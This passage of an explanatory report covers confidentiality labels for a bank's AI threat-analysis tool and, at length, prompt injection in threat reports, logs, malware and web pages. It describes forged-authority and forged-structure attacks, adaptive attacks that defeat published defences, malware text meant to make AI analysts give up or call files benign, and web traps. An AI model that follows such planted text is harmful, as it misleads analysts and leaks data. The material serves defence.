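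The opposing argument is that the provider is a separate organisation that holds a copy of the text, perhaps for weeks. Its staff may review stored requests for abuse, and a court may order it to hand them over. CISA's guide supports this view more directly. It says an organisation needs the originator's permission to give TLP:AMBER or TLP:AMBER+STRICT information to companies that provide its cybersecurity services or other services, such as payments or websites. It also advises originators deciding whether to give permission to remember that a provider may be from another country.

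CISA's 2022 guide does not cover language models, but a company that runs a model for the bank is a service provider in the ordinary sense. For the industry report, CISA's reading is also closer to the label's wording, which limits sharing to the organisation. The bank should therefore get permission before it sends the report to an outside model. It can ask each time, or get standing permission by having the source add a line to its reports that allows sharing with service providers. Standing permission is more practical for a tool that reads hundreds of reports.

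The bank's own logs have no outside originator, but they can be just as sensitive. *Policy-Guided Threat Hunting* (Sahay, Eapen and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that ranks network traffic by suspicion and sends the highest-ranked flows to ChatGPT for analysis. The researchers did this to limit processing and errors, and it also reduces the amount of data that leaves the network. But the flows it sends are the ones most likely to reveal a break-in. The researchers used a public dataset and simulated traffic, whereas a bank would be sending out a list of its machines that look compromised.

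### The US rule for government information

ISOO sets rules for how US agencies handle classified information and controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is not classified but still requires protection under a law, regulation or government-wide policy. In Notice 2026-01, dated 30 March 2026, ISOO (2026) prohibits agency staff from entering either kind into an AI system if any of three conditions holds:

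- The system is "Internet-enabled".
- It is connected to infrastructure outside the agency's control.
- It is "otherwise connected" to an environment without accreditation for classified information or without the required protection for CUI.

Read literally, an internet connection alone triggers the ban, regardless of the provider's contract terms. But the word "otherwise" could mean that accreditation is the test in all three cases, which would permit an accredited cloud service. The clause about CUI is also garbled. It literally bans environments that "meet the standards", when it must mean those that do not.

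The notice advises each agency to involve its chief information officer, chief information security officer, CUI programme manager, classification staff and IT staff before deciding which systems may hold protected information. Agencies should also add guidance on AI to their policies for both kinds of information. The existing rules on safeguarding and access still apply in full.

ISOO also describes three types of AI system for use in those discussions. An open system takes in new information and may change its behaviour as a result, like a chatbot that learns from its users. A closed system stays the same until an administrator changes it. An asymmetric system takes in outside information but does not use or share what the user provides beyond the session or a boundary set by the administrator. ISOO considers the asymmetric type better at protecting users' data, but the notice does not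 exempt it from the ban. The bank's tool would not qualify as asymmetric even on the bank's own servers, because `lookup_domain` and `send_message` can both send data out.

The ban applies to agency personnel, so it does not cover the bank. According to ISOO's later notice on the CUI programme, its guidance can bind others through a law, regulation or contract. If the bank holds CUI under a government contract, it needs to check the terms of that contract.

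### Local models, isolated services and redaction

**A local model** runs on hardware the bank controls, so no text goes to a model provider. *A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026) compared GLM 5.2, which anyone can download and run, with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. GLM 5.2 was about as good as the other two at identifying attackers' techniques from records of malware, but weaker at picking out malicious files and addresses. About 51% of the items it reported were correct, compared with 78% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 71% for GPT-5.5, so an analyst would have to discard nearly half of its list.

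**A contractually isolated service** uses the provider's model under a contract that can rule out training on the bank's data, limit storage and staff access, and give the bank exclusive control. This lowers the risk of a leak but does not replace permission from the source of the industry report, who is not a party to the contract.

The bank can also use both models and choose between them by label. Under 2026 guidance from Australia's Department of Finance, the classification of the data, not the task, determines which AI tool staff may use, as IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules* describes. At the bank, a request could start on an outside model and move to the local one before the industry report enters the context. It would then have to stay there, since every later call includes the report.

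**Redaction** removes sensitive details before the text leaves the bank. In a survey by Vasan and colleagues, this task worried practitioners most. Of 18 people who produce threat reports, 17 had difficulty keeping private information out of what they share, and 14 saw this as a task for AI. But sending a full report to an outside model for redaction means "disclosing exactly what the organization is trying to protect", so the redaction has to happen inside the bank.

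A redaction tool has to work out who each detail belongs to. It should remove the victim's machine names but keep the attacker's, and the two can look identical. Vasan and colleagues tested this by inserting the identity of an invented victim into published incident reports. They scored three models on four reports containing 92 identifying values, such as names and internal addresses, and 10 phrases that hinted at the victim's industry, size or region. They used two prompts, one prioritising the victim's privacy and the other the report's usefulness.

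| Model | Priority | Identifying values missed, of 92 | Other values removed | Descriptive phrases removed, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Privacy | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Privacy | 1 | 50 | 10 |
| GLM 5.2 | Privacy | 3 | 11 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Usefulness | 8 | 12 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | Usefulness | 10 | 21 | 3 |
| GLM 5.2 | Usefulness | 3 | 12 | 1 |

When privacy took priority, the models found nearly all the sensitive details, and GLM 5.2 did well enough to make local redaction realistic. But a single missed name can identify the victim, so a person should check the result. When usefulness took priority, all three models left in the same three internal addresses. Some internal addresses are private but also useful, because they show the attacker's route through the network. Vasan and colleagues conclude that organisations need explicit policies on which details to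 keep, since a model cannot settle that trade-off by itself.

Redaction would not help with the domain in the bank's request. If the software removes the name, the model has nothing to investigate.

**Consistent replacement**, or pseudonymisation, replaces each sensitive value with the same placeholder every time it appears. If one machine becomes HOST-1 throughout the logs, the model can still link its contact with the domain on Monday to the files it copied on Tuesday. Blanking out the name would lose that connection. The bank keeps the table that matches placeholders to real names. Its software changes HOST-1 back to the real name before running `query_logs`, and again before the analyst reads the answer.

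The placeholders should be random. A plain hash, a fixed-length code computed from the value, would be unsafe for internet addresses. The older IPv4 format has only about 4.3 billion addresses, so someone could hash them all and look for matches. Using new placeholders for each investigation also stops the provider from following one machine across many requests. Neither measure hides descriptive details, and the bank's size and region may be enough to identify it. The industry report keeps its label after the names are replaced, because TLP:AMBER+STRICT covers the information in the report as well as the names.

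### The label on a summary

A confidentiality label is metadata stating who may read a piece of data. Liu's rule for stored memories extends to any text that draws on several sources: only people entitled to all of them may read it. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, the readers of a summary are:

{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

The symbol ∩ means the people in both sets. Neither A nor D may read the summary, because it could reveal the second document to A and the first to D. The calculation must include every document in the context, even those the summary does not quote, because nobody can reliably tell which passages influenced the model's wording.

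TLP colours alone are not enough for this calculation. Suppose one TLP:RED note went to A and B, and another went to B and C. A summary of both is TLP:RED, but the colour does not show that only B may read it. According to EclecticIQ's documentation, STIX 2.1 has no rule for combining several TLP labels, whereas STIX 1.2 used the strictest. Software should store the set of permitted readers and display the colour for people.

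At the bank, the context contains three sources. The TLP:RED note does not affect the result because the access control list excluded it. Suppose the other lists are as follows.

| Text | Readers | TLP | PAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post | Anyone | Treated as CLEAR | Treated as CLEAR |
| Industry report | Analyst, two responders, fraud manager | AMBER+STRICT | AMBER |
| Internal logs | Analyst, two responders, network engineer | None; internal to the bank | None |
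| **Summary** | **Analyst, two responders** | **AMBER+STRICT** | **AMBER** |

Of the two sources, the fraud manager may read only the industry report and the network engineer only the logs, so neither may read the summary, which draws on both. PAP labels are combined separately, and an action is permissible only if every source that informed it permits that action. The software rather than the model should write the TLP and PAP labels at the top of the summary, since planted text could cause the model to write TLP:CLEAR.

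If the TLP:RED note had entered the context, only its two recipients would have been entitled to read the answer, which would have excluded the analyst who asked the question.

### Why labels tighten, and who may relax them

Only people entitled to read every source should be able to read a text that combines them, so adding a source can never widen the readership and often narrows it. Suppose a weekly briefing draws on 20 documents, and a colleague has an independent 90% chance of being entitled to read each one. The chance that the colleague is allowed to read the whole briefing is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Real permissions overlap more than this, because people in the same team tend to have access to the same files. But if a tool keeps reusing its own summaries, the restrictions accumulate, and eventually hardly anyone is allowed to read what it produces.

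An organisation may also have to tighten a label when it passes information on. Suppose the bank runs cybersecurity for a subsidiary and sends it a TLP:AMBER report. Under CISA's guidance, the bank should relabel the copy TLP:AMBER+STRICT. Otherwise the subsidiary could send it to its own clients, and those clients could send it to theirs, until TLP:AMBER meant much the same as TLP:GREEN.

The bank can slow this down by keeping restricted text out of contexts that do not need it. The tool can write a public summary for a wider audience in a fresh context that contains only the blog post. It can also write each part of a long report in a separate context and label the parts separately. The software can track these labels automatically as the agent works.

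When the bank needs to relax a label, who can approve the change depends on where the restriction came from. Only whoever supplied the industry report can permit wider sharing of its contents, while the bank can decide for its own logs. For the summary, the bank needs approval from the owner of each source that excludes the intended reader. The analyst cannot relax the label alone, and the model should not do so either.

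An expiry date avoids some of these requests. Under ISOO's Notice 2026-07, US agencies must give all CUI a specific date or event that ends the controls. They must also tell every authorised holder the outcome of a challenge to a marking. TLP has no built-in expiry, but the bank can ask a source to state in the report when wider sharing may begin. The bank's software should list the sources behind each summary, so that it can update who may read the summary when a label changes.

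## Prompt injection in threat reports, logs and malware

A confidentiality label controls who may read a document, but doesn't show whether the text is trustworthy. The bank treats the blog post about the criminal group as public, so the tool may quote it to anyone, but the post contains the hidden instruction. Attackers can plant text in much of what a security analyst reads, because the analyst's job is to examine what attackers have written, sent and built.

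### How hostile text reaches the tool

**Reports and feeds.** Anyone, including an attacker, can publish a blog post about a criminal group. Even an honest report can contain an attacker's words, because researchers quote phishing emails, commands and log lines. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published an article on prompt injection with a note above the summary. It tells readers not to follow the commands below or run text recognition on the images, which is advice only software would need. The note is well meant, but a model receives it as another instruction inside a document.

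**Log fields.** When a program contacts a web server, the server records the address the program requested and its user agent, a line of text that identifies the program. The sender chooses both. An attacker also chooses the usernames to try on a login page and the domain names that an infected machine looks up. Pandey and Bhujang point out that a single request can contain both an attack and an instruction telling the model to ignore the attack. The defender's logging system then passes that instruction to the model.

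**Emails under investigation.** The sender of a phishing email writes its subject, body and attachments. When an employee reports the email, software may extract text that the employee never saw, such as white letters on a white background.

**Malware samples.** Analysis software pulls readable text and other details out of a suspicious file and passes them to the model. The malware's author can add any text to the file without changing what the program does.

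The bank cannot throw this material away, because it is the evidence. A user agent may identify the attacker's scanning tool, and text inside malware may reveal the server that controls it. Planted instructions are useful too. In November 2025 the security company Koi found a malicious JavaScript package with a sentence written to convince AI scanners that the code was legitimate. The sentence never ran as code, but Koi's detection engine flagged the package because of it.

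A filter that discarded every document with suspicious wording would also remove much of what analysts need. When Google searched an archive of the public web for known injection phrases, most matches were harmless, and many came from research papers, educational posts and security articles about prompt injection.

### Attacks on the verdict and attacks that seek an action

The hidden instruction in the bank's blog post has two parts. The first tells the model to call the domain safe, which is an attack on the verdict because it aims to put a wrong judgement in the analyst's summary. The second is an attempt to trigger an action, since it tells the model to send the summary outside the bank.

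Software can block an action that a prompt injection requests by refusing the tool call, but this does not protect the model's verdict. Injected text can change the verdict when the model reads it, without any tool call, and the attack succeeds if a person believes the answer.

A false verdict can also cause an action indirectly. The analyst asked the tool to block the domain if it is malicious. If planted text leads the model to wrongly link the criminal group to a domain belonging to one of the bank's payment processors, the tool requests the block as the analyst instructed, and the call looks legitimate.

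Some attackers try to make the model stop or refuse before it reaches a verdict. Several malware samples from 2026 contain text for this purpose.

### The log study

Pandey and Bhujang tested attacks on the verdict using synthetic logs. For each task they generated 200 entries, 120 malicious and 80 harmless. The malicious ones recorded activity such as SQL injection, password attacks and smuggling data through domain lookups. They planted text in each malicious entry, in one randomly chosen field that an attacker could control. The analyst was GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

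They compared four types of planted text:

- **Direct override** orders the model to disregard its earlier instructions and call the event benign.
- **Forged authority** imitates a note from the security team saying that the event is already approved.
- **Forged structure** imitates the markup that ends a log entry and adds a false conclusion after it.
- **Disguised encoding** puts a prefix on an order to make it look like encoded data. The order itself remains in plain text, so this was not a test of real encoding.

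The model's three tasks were to label each event, summarise it and recommend a response. An attack on labelling succeeded if the model called a malicious event benign. An attack on a summary succeeded if the model accepted the planted instruction, left out the malicious activity, or reached a benign conclusion that the log contradicted. An attack on a recommendation succeeded if the model advised doing nothing or discouraged escalation.

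The researchers ran every combination under four levels of defence. The undefended version passed the fields to the model as plain text. The "tags" version marked each field's boundaries and warned the model that the contents were untrusted data. The third version added a filter that replaced likely injection text with a placeholder. The fourth kept the tags, dropped the filter and restricted the output to a fixed form, such as one of three labels or one of three prewritten recommendations.

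The direct override never changed a label, and disguised encoding failed on every task. The table gives the success rates of forged authority and forged structure, each based on 120 malicious entries.

| Attack and task | No defence | Tags | Tags and filter | Tags and fixed output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged authority, label | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Forged authority, summary | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
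| Forged authority, recommendation | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Forged structure, label | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Forged structure, summary | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Forged structure, recommendation | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |
| **Average of all four attack types and three tasks** | **26.6%** | **17.3%** | **13.2%** | **11.8%** |

Forged authority caused the undefended classifier to miss 82 of the 120 malicious events. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that the style of a text can influence a model more than the tags around it.

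The averages in the last row understate the risk because half the attack types they cover seldom or never worked. An attacker who had tried the alternatives would use forged authority or forged structure. For those two types, the average is 50.5% without defences, 23.5% with fixed output and 22.5% with the filter.

Fixed output had the lowest overall average but was not the best choice for every task. When output was fixed, forged authority hid 33% of malicious events from the classifier, compared with 15% with tags alone. Each figure has a margin of error of roughly seven to nine percentage points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Pandey and Bhujang explain that fixed output restricts the model's answer only after the model has read the forged note. They also suggest that limiting the choice of answers led the model to classify more events as benign.

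### Why a search for "benign" missed most corrupted summaries

Forged structure corrupted 96% of undefended summaries, but the researchers counted none that explicitly labelled the event benign. The corrupted summaries left out the attack, described it mildly or concluded that nobody needed to act. The paper's only sample summary says the event was classified as benign, which is hard to reconcile with a count of zero. Forged authority corrupted 49% of summaries but produced an explicit benign label in only 7%.

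A monitor that looked for the word "benign" would therefore miss nearly all of these failures. A summary that omits an attack may contain no false statement to detect, so the monitor needs to check the summary against what it should have included. At the bank, the alert that started the investigation usually names a type of suspicious activity, so software could check whether the summary mentions it.

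Pandey and Bhujang recommend requiring the model to cite the log fields it relied on whenever it judges activity to be benign. An analyst could then see, for example, that the only evidence was text the attacker had typed into a username box.

### Evidence from newer models

The log study tested one small model on invented logs, and the attacker could not adjust the text after seeing the results. Such findings can also date quickly. The researchers had calibrated a simulator to earlier publications on prompt injection, and it predicted that direct overrides would hide 92% of malicious events from an undefended classifier, but in the actual test they hid none.

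Nobody appears to have repeated the log study on a newer model. The closest evidence is in *ALIBI*, where Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested three larger models on malware. They added text to malicious Windows programs to present each one as legitimate security software. The text never ran, and the programs' suspicious features remained visible.

Gemini 2.5 Pro originally classified 35 of the 50 programs as malicious. With the cover story added, it classified 30 of those 35 as benign. Direct orders to the model changed none of the 35 to benign, and direct overrides also changed no labels in the log study.

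GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 did not call any of the 35 programs benign, but GPT-5.5 Pro gave 71% of them a weaker verdict than malicious, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so for 43%. Both figures may overstate the effect of the attack, because Choi and colleagues selected the programs by Gemini's original verdicts, and the other two models may have rated some of them as merely suspicious from the start. Both models also reported lower confidence in some verdicts that did not change. These changes matter in a busy security team, where analysts may work through the queue in order of severity.

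The cover story worked best when it explained the program's behaviour. Security software and Windows malware both monitor other programs and capture what is on the screen. The researchers also tested 40 malicious Linux programs, which looked more like tools for taking over internet-connected devices. Gemini classified 16 of these as benign, while GPT-5.5 Pro gave a weaker verdict on one and Claude Opus 4.7 on three.

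Warning Gemini to distrust claims inside the file reduced the number of benign verdicts on the Windows programs from 29 to 15 out of 35. Choi and colleagues therefore recommend that ordinary software check what it can before the model gives a verdict. For instance, if text in a file names a well-known vendor, software can check the digital signature to verify that the vendor signed the file, and include the result in the model's input.

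Models also make mistakes when nobody is trying to mislead them. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), a study of how agents gather evidence, compared several approaches on 1,247 alerts from a four-day attack scenario. Every approach missed at least 40.4% of the alerts related to the attack. The researchers then built a system that challenges each proposed decision and requires stronger evidence before dismissing an alert. It missed 3.1% of the attack-related alerts and referred 18.4% of alerts to analysts.

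The bank should therefore test its tool on the same logs with and without planted text, so that it can tell how many errors the planted text caused. The log study did not test logs without planted text, but its results for disguised encoding provide a rough baseline. Disguised encoding never succeeded on any task, so the attacks themselves probably caused the much higher rates for forged authority and forged structure.

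### macOS.Gaslight

*macOS.Gaslight* (SentinelLABS, June 2026) describes malware that contains text aimed at AI analysts. The malware gives its operator remote control of a Mac and includes a module for stealing browser data and the file that holds saved passwords. SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, has high confidence that it belongs to a group of malware aligned with North Korea.

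The file contains a block of about 3.5 kilobytes with 38 fabricated system messages. Their formatting imitates the markers that an AI triage tool might put around the material it examines, so a model could mistake them for messages from the tool's own software. Some report expired credentials, insufficient memory, a full disk or repeated failures, and others give false warnings about security flaws. SentinelLABS concludes that the aim was to make an agent give up, cut its analysis short or refuse to continue.

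It is not known whether this has ever worked. SentinelLABS studied the file without running it, and reports no test of the messages on a model and no case of a triage tool stopping. It does not name a product whose format the messages copy. Someone uploaded the sample on 22 May to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many detection engines, and the static engines there still did not detect it when SentinelLABS published a month later. This is not evidence that the fake messages work, because static engines look for known patterns in a file and do not process the messages as a language model would.

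SentinelLABS names three earlier cases, each of which used a single block of text or a single marker.

Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes Skynet, a Windows malware sample uploaded in June 2025. It contained one direct instruction for AI models to report that the file was clean. Check Point gave the code to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and both ignored the instruction. The program looked unfinished, and the researchers could only guess why its author had included the text.

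The **Hades** campaign hides malicious code in packages that software developers install. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) quotes a technical description of one file, and SC Media attributes that description to the security company Socket. The file opens with a long comment containing fake system instructions and text about nuclear and biological weapons. The computer skips the comment when it runs the program, but a model reading from the top may refuse to continue and never reach the malicious code.

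There is one sign that this could work. Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* reports that when a user on X asked Anthropic's Fable to scan the file, the system paused the chat. The article calls this test unscientific, and a company's malware scanner may be set up differently from a public chat service. Socket's researchers note that conventional methods, such as pattern matching and rules about a program's behaviour, still work on the file.

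Hades takes advantage of a safety feature, so its text may work better on models that refuse more reliably to discuss weapons. The bank's software should treat a refusal or an interrupted analysis as unfinished work and pass the file to a person. If the software recorded "no malware found" instead, the attacker would succeed even though the model never judged the file safe.

According to SentinelLABS, leaked code from the Shai-Hulud malware contained a string intended to stop Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from analysing it. SentinelLABS does not say whether anyone tested the string. Datadog Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source* (2026), an analysis of the leaked code, reports that the malware also adds a settings file to a victim's code repository. Claude Code automatically runs commands from this file when a developer starts a session there, so the attacker can launch the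 malware without prompt injection.

### Injection on the public web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) measured how common planted instructions are on ordinary websites. The researchers searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 known phrases and reviewed the matches. They confirmed 12,075 instances on 9,676 pages among 1.2 billion addresses, or about one page in 124,000. About 57% of the original matches were false alarms, such as tutorials.

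The sites' owners had placed 81% of the instances of planted text, often to keep automated readers away from their content. The researchers also ran targeted searches of internet-facing servers, which brought the total to 15,387 instances. They sorted these by aim, and some had more than one.

| Aim | Instances |
|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 |
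| Find out whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |

Even a defensive instruction could cause trouble for the bank. Of the instances meant to identify AI visitors, 598 were traps that told an agent to contact an outside address or otherwise reveal itself. If the criminal group put a trap like this on its own website and the bank's tool followed the instruction, the group would learn that someone was investigating, which PAP:AMBER is meant to prevent.

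Google's scan, published in April 2026, also used Common Crawl. It found pranks, attempts to improve search rankings and efforts to deter AI agents, along with a small number of crude attempts to steal data or delete files. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the underlying counts, so the increase could be only a few pages.

Security companies have found more serious examples on individual sites. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes text meant to commit financial fraud, destroy data, steal access keys and disrupt AI services. Most of these examples are meant to make an AI tool take an action. Unit 42 reports its first observed case of text meant to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer, which is an attempt to influence the tool's verdict.

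The planted instructions rarely work on a model that is only summarising a page. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of them and asked 13 models to summarise the pages in four formats, making 5,200 runs. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 4.2% for small models and 0.6% for commercial models that cannot be downloaded. In six runs, a model pointed out the planted instruction but still followed it.

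Models followed 3.9% of the instructions in plain text, but only 1.1% in HTML, the code behind a web page. About 70% of instances were in places that a browser never displays, such as comments and metadata. HTML shows where this text sits in the page, whereas conversion to plain text mixes it with the visible article. Part of the difference arose because long HTML pages exceeded some models' limits, causing errors in 20% of runs. But models also followed 1.1% of the instructions in a compact snapshot of the rendered page, which caused errors in only 3.5% of runs.

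This matters for the bank because its search index may store documents as plain text. An analyst who opened the blog post in a browser would probably see nothing unusual, but the model would receive the hidden instruction as part of the article. The bank's software could record which passages were hidden on the original page and flag them for the analyst.

The low success rates on the web are a poor guide to how often a determined attacker would succeed. Khodayari and colleagues searched for familiar phrases, and 99% of the instances they found tried to replace the model's task outright, which was among the least effective attacks in the log study. A forged note from a security team or a plausible cover story may contain none of those phrases, so the search could have missed it. Both large scans also covered only public web material, so the bank would have to search its own logs, reported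 emails and malware samples to find out how often planted text reaches its analysts.

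## Reducing injection with prompts, filters and model training

Developers can make planted instructions less likely to work in five main ways: marking untrusted text, removing suspicious strings from it, screening it with a detector model, restricting the form of the model's answers, or training the model to rank instructions by source. At the bank, each would reduce but not eliminate the chance that the blog post's hidden instruction changes the summary or sends it outside. The published success rates of these defences depend heavily on how hard the testers tried to break them.

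*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attacks that adapted to each defence. In their original tests, most of the defences had attack success rates near zero, but those tests mostly replayed known attacks or used general attack software that took no account of the defence. Nasr and colleagues used programs that proposed texts to plant, scored how close each came to the attacker's goal, and used the best ones to write the next round. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition.

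Two of the 12 defences deal mainly with jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model break its rules. The table covers the other ten.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks parts of the context with delimiters | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detector models | Above 90% |
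| PIGuard | Detector model | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether a document distracts a model from a secret task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |
| StruQ | Trains the model to separate instructions from data | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist planted instructions | 96% |

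The researchers tested different defences on different tasks, so the table does not rank the defences. They also gave the attackers plenty of computing power and, in attacks on detectors, access to the detector's scores. A criminal group would not see these scores from the bank's system, but it could buy or download many of the same models and detectors and practise on them before planting anything in the bank's logs.

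### Marking untrusted text

The software places delimiters around each retrieved document and tells the model to treat everything between them as data. If the software generates a new random delimiter for each request, an attacker cannot write a matching closing delimiter in advance. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the documents, so that any text an attacker has planted in them is not the last thing in the context.

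With these defences, attack success rates were as low as 1% for a fixed set of attacks on simulated office tasks. The adaptive attacks worked by presenting the harmful step as part of the user's own task. One planted text imitated an access-control message requiring a one-time validation before posting to a channel. The "validation" was inviting an outsider to the workspace. Repeating the user's request does not help here, because the planted text presents the invitation as a condition for completing that request.

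Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference in which kinds of attack worked with and without prompting defences. The bank should still use marking because it takes very little effort, but should not rely on it to stop an attacker who has practised.

### Removing suspicious strings

Scrubbing software removes likely injection text, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, fake system messages or invisible characters, before a document enters the model's context. This works against attackers who copy well-known phrases. Pandey and Bhujang's filter lowered the average attack success rate in their log study but did not reliably stop notes forged to look as if they came from a security team.

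An attacker can evade a phrase filter by rewording the phrase, translating it or splitting it across two log fields that the model will read together. Deleting text can also create the forbidden phrase. A filter that deletes the word "ignore" in a single pass turns "igignorenore" into "ignore". Replacing the match with a visible placeholder avoids this.

Because the removed text may be evidence, the bank's software should keep the original for the analyst, give the model the cleaned copy, and record what it removed.

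For web pages, the software can pass on only the text that a browser would display, which would keep the blog post's hidden instruction away from the model. But the blog's author could instead write in the visible article that a security company had taken over the group's domain and made it harmless. No string filter would remove that sentence, because it contains no instruction and similar sentences in honest reports are often true.

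### Detector models

A detector is a separate model that scores how likely a document is to contain an injection. The software holds back any document that scores above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also stops more harmless documents. Three of the four detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested were versions of BERT, a small language model from 2018, further trained on examples of harmless and hostile text.

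Many of the texts that got past the detectors looked like ordinary office notes. One was a notice of a new company policy requiring staff to log each rescheduled meeting by deleting a particular file. A detector strict enough to catch that note would also flag many genuine policies.

False alarms are a problem even when attackers don't adapt to the detector. Suppose it flags 95% of hostile documents and 1% of harmless ones, and the bank runs it on 10,000 documents, of which 10 are hostile. It would flag about 100 harmless documents and about 10 hostile ones.

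- **Real alarms:** 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- **False alarms:** 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9
- **Total:** about 109 alarms, of which 9 or 10 are real

At two minutes per alarm, an analyst would spend more than three and a half hours finding nine or ten hostile documents. If the software discarded flagged documents automatically, the bank would lose about 100 harmless ones. About half the alarms would be real if the false alarm rate fell to 0.1%. Detecting every hostile document would barely change the workload.

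A larger share of alarms are false when attacks are rarer. Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions on about one web page in 124,000. At that rate, most batches of 10,000 pages would contain none, but the detector would still raise about 100 false alarms per batch.

Some detectors look at how a document changes a model's behaviour. Data Sentinel gives a model a secret key and asks it to repeat the key while ignoring the document. If the model fails, the detector treats the document as hostile. In the tests, the user asked a model whether messages were positive or negative, but the attacker wanted it to classify them as spam. The planted text described the user's request as one step in detecting spam, which changed the task without triggering the detector.

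MELON runs the agent once with the user's request and again with a harmless request to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the instruction to make it probably came from a document. Attackers who knew the design told the model to ignore the planted instruction when it was only summarising, so the harmful call appeared in the first run but not the second. MELON would also miss the first part of the bank's hidden instruction, because describing the domain as safe involves no tool call.

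### Restricting output to fixed forms

An analyst tool can require the model to fill in a form, with fields such as a verdict from a short list and the identifiers of the relevant log records. The software can enforce the form as the model writes, by excluding any next token that would break it, or reject an answer that does not fit the form afterwards. A field that accepts only a few fixed values cannot contain a web link, a stolen password or a false explanation.

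However, a fixed output format still permits the verdict "benign", which may be the one an attacker wants. This is why forged notes still hid a third of the malicious events in the log study when the output was fixed. The form should include "insufficient evidence" for cases where the model cannot determine whether an event is malicious or benign, and the software should send those cases to a person.

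The bank's analyst also wants a written summary, which cannot be a fixed form. The tool could produce both and send only the form to the software that handles alerts and blocks. Planted text in the summary could then mislead the analyst but could not reach that software.

### Training models to rank instructions by source

Developers can train a model to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the system message usually has the most authority, the user's request has less, and tool output has none. The training examples contain conflicts between these levels. For example, a user might ask for a summary of an email that contains an order to forward private files. The developer rewards the model for writing the summary and ignoring the order.

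This training depends on the model recognising where each piece of text came from. Most of the successful attacks on StruQ imitated a system message, which fits Ye and colleagues' finding that a text's style can outweigh its role tags. Only 2% of attacks on MetaSecAlign succeeded in a fixed test, but 96% of adaptive attacks did.

An instruction hierarchy also offers little protection against false information. The model is supposed to ignore instructions in a threat report but use the facts in it. A false claim that a domain is harmless isn't an instruction, so the hierarchy gives the model no reason to ignore it.

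Nasr and colleagues compare these failures with earlier work on image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks did not protect a model from new ones. Models became meaningfully robust only when researchers generated fresh attacks against them throughout training. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company now trains through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. OpenAI uses the attacker to find weaknesses in its models and make them more robust. It also reports that its latest models score near the maximum on common robustness tests, so those tests no longer show much difference between them.

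### Injection rates for current models

GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, according to OpenAI figures published on 7 October 2026 and cited by Cross (2026) in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. Indirect attacks, the kind in the bank's blog post, therefore succeeded 2.87% of the time. In August, about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The August figures are shares of attempts in OpenAI's test environments, so they do not give the probability of a breach at a particular company.

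A single attack success rate does not show what happens when an attacker keeps trying. VentureBeat compared the developers' safety documents from spring 2026 and found that only Anthropic's showed how the success rate rose with the number of attempts. Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, includes a test by the security company Gray Swan. Gray Swan chose 1,804 attacks from public competitions because they had worked on several models, and ran them in 37 scenarios. The table gives the probability that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts.

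| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

Results can change when the test changes. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported an earlier Gray Swan result for Opus 5 of 2.0% after 15 attempts. The September figure was 4.8%, but by then the reported results covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and Anthropic had changed which safeguards were active.

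Anthropic warns that fixed lists of attacks can give a false sense of security, and reports tests with an attacker trained on the test scenarios. The table shows the results for Fable 5.1. The extra safeguards in the coding and screen-control tests are detectors that inspect tool results. In the browser test, they also include a classifier that can block tool calls.

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Successful attempts with safeguards | Scenarios broken with safeguards |
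|---|---|---|---|---|---|
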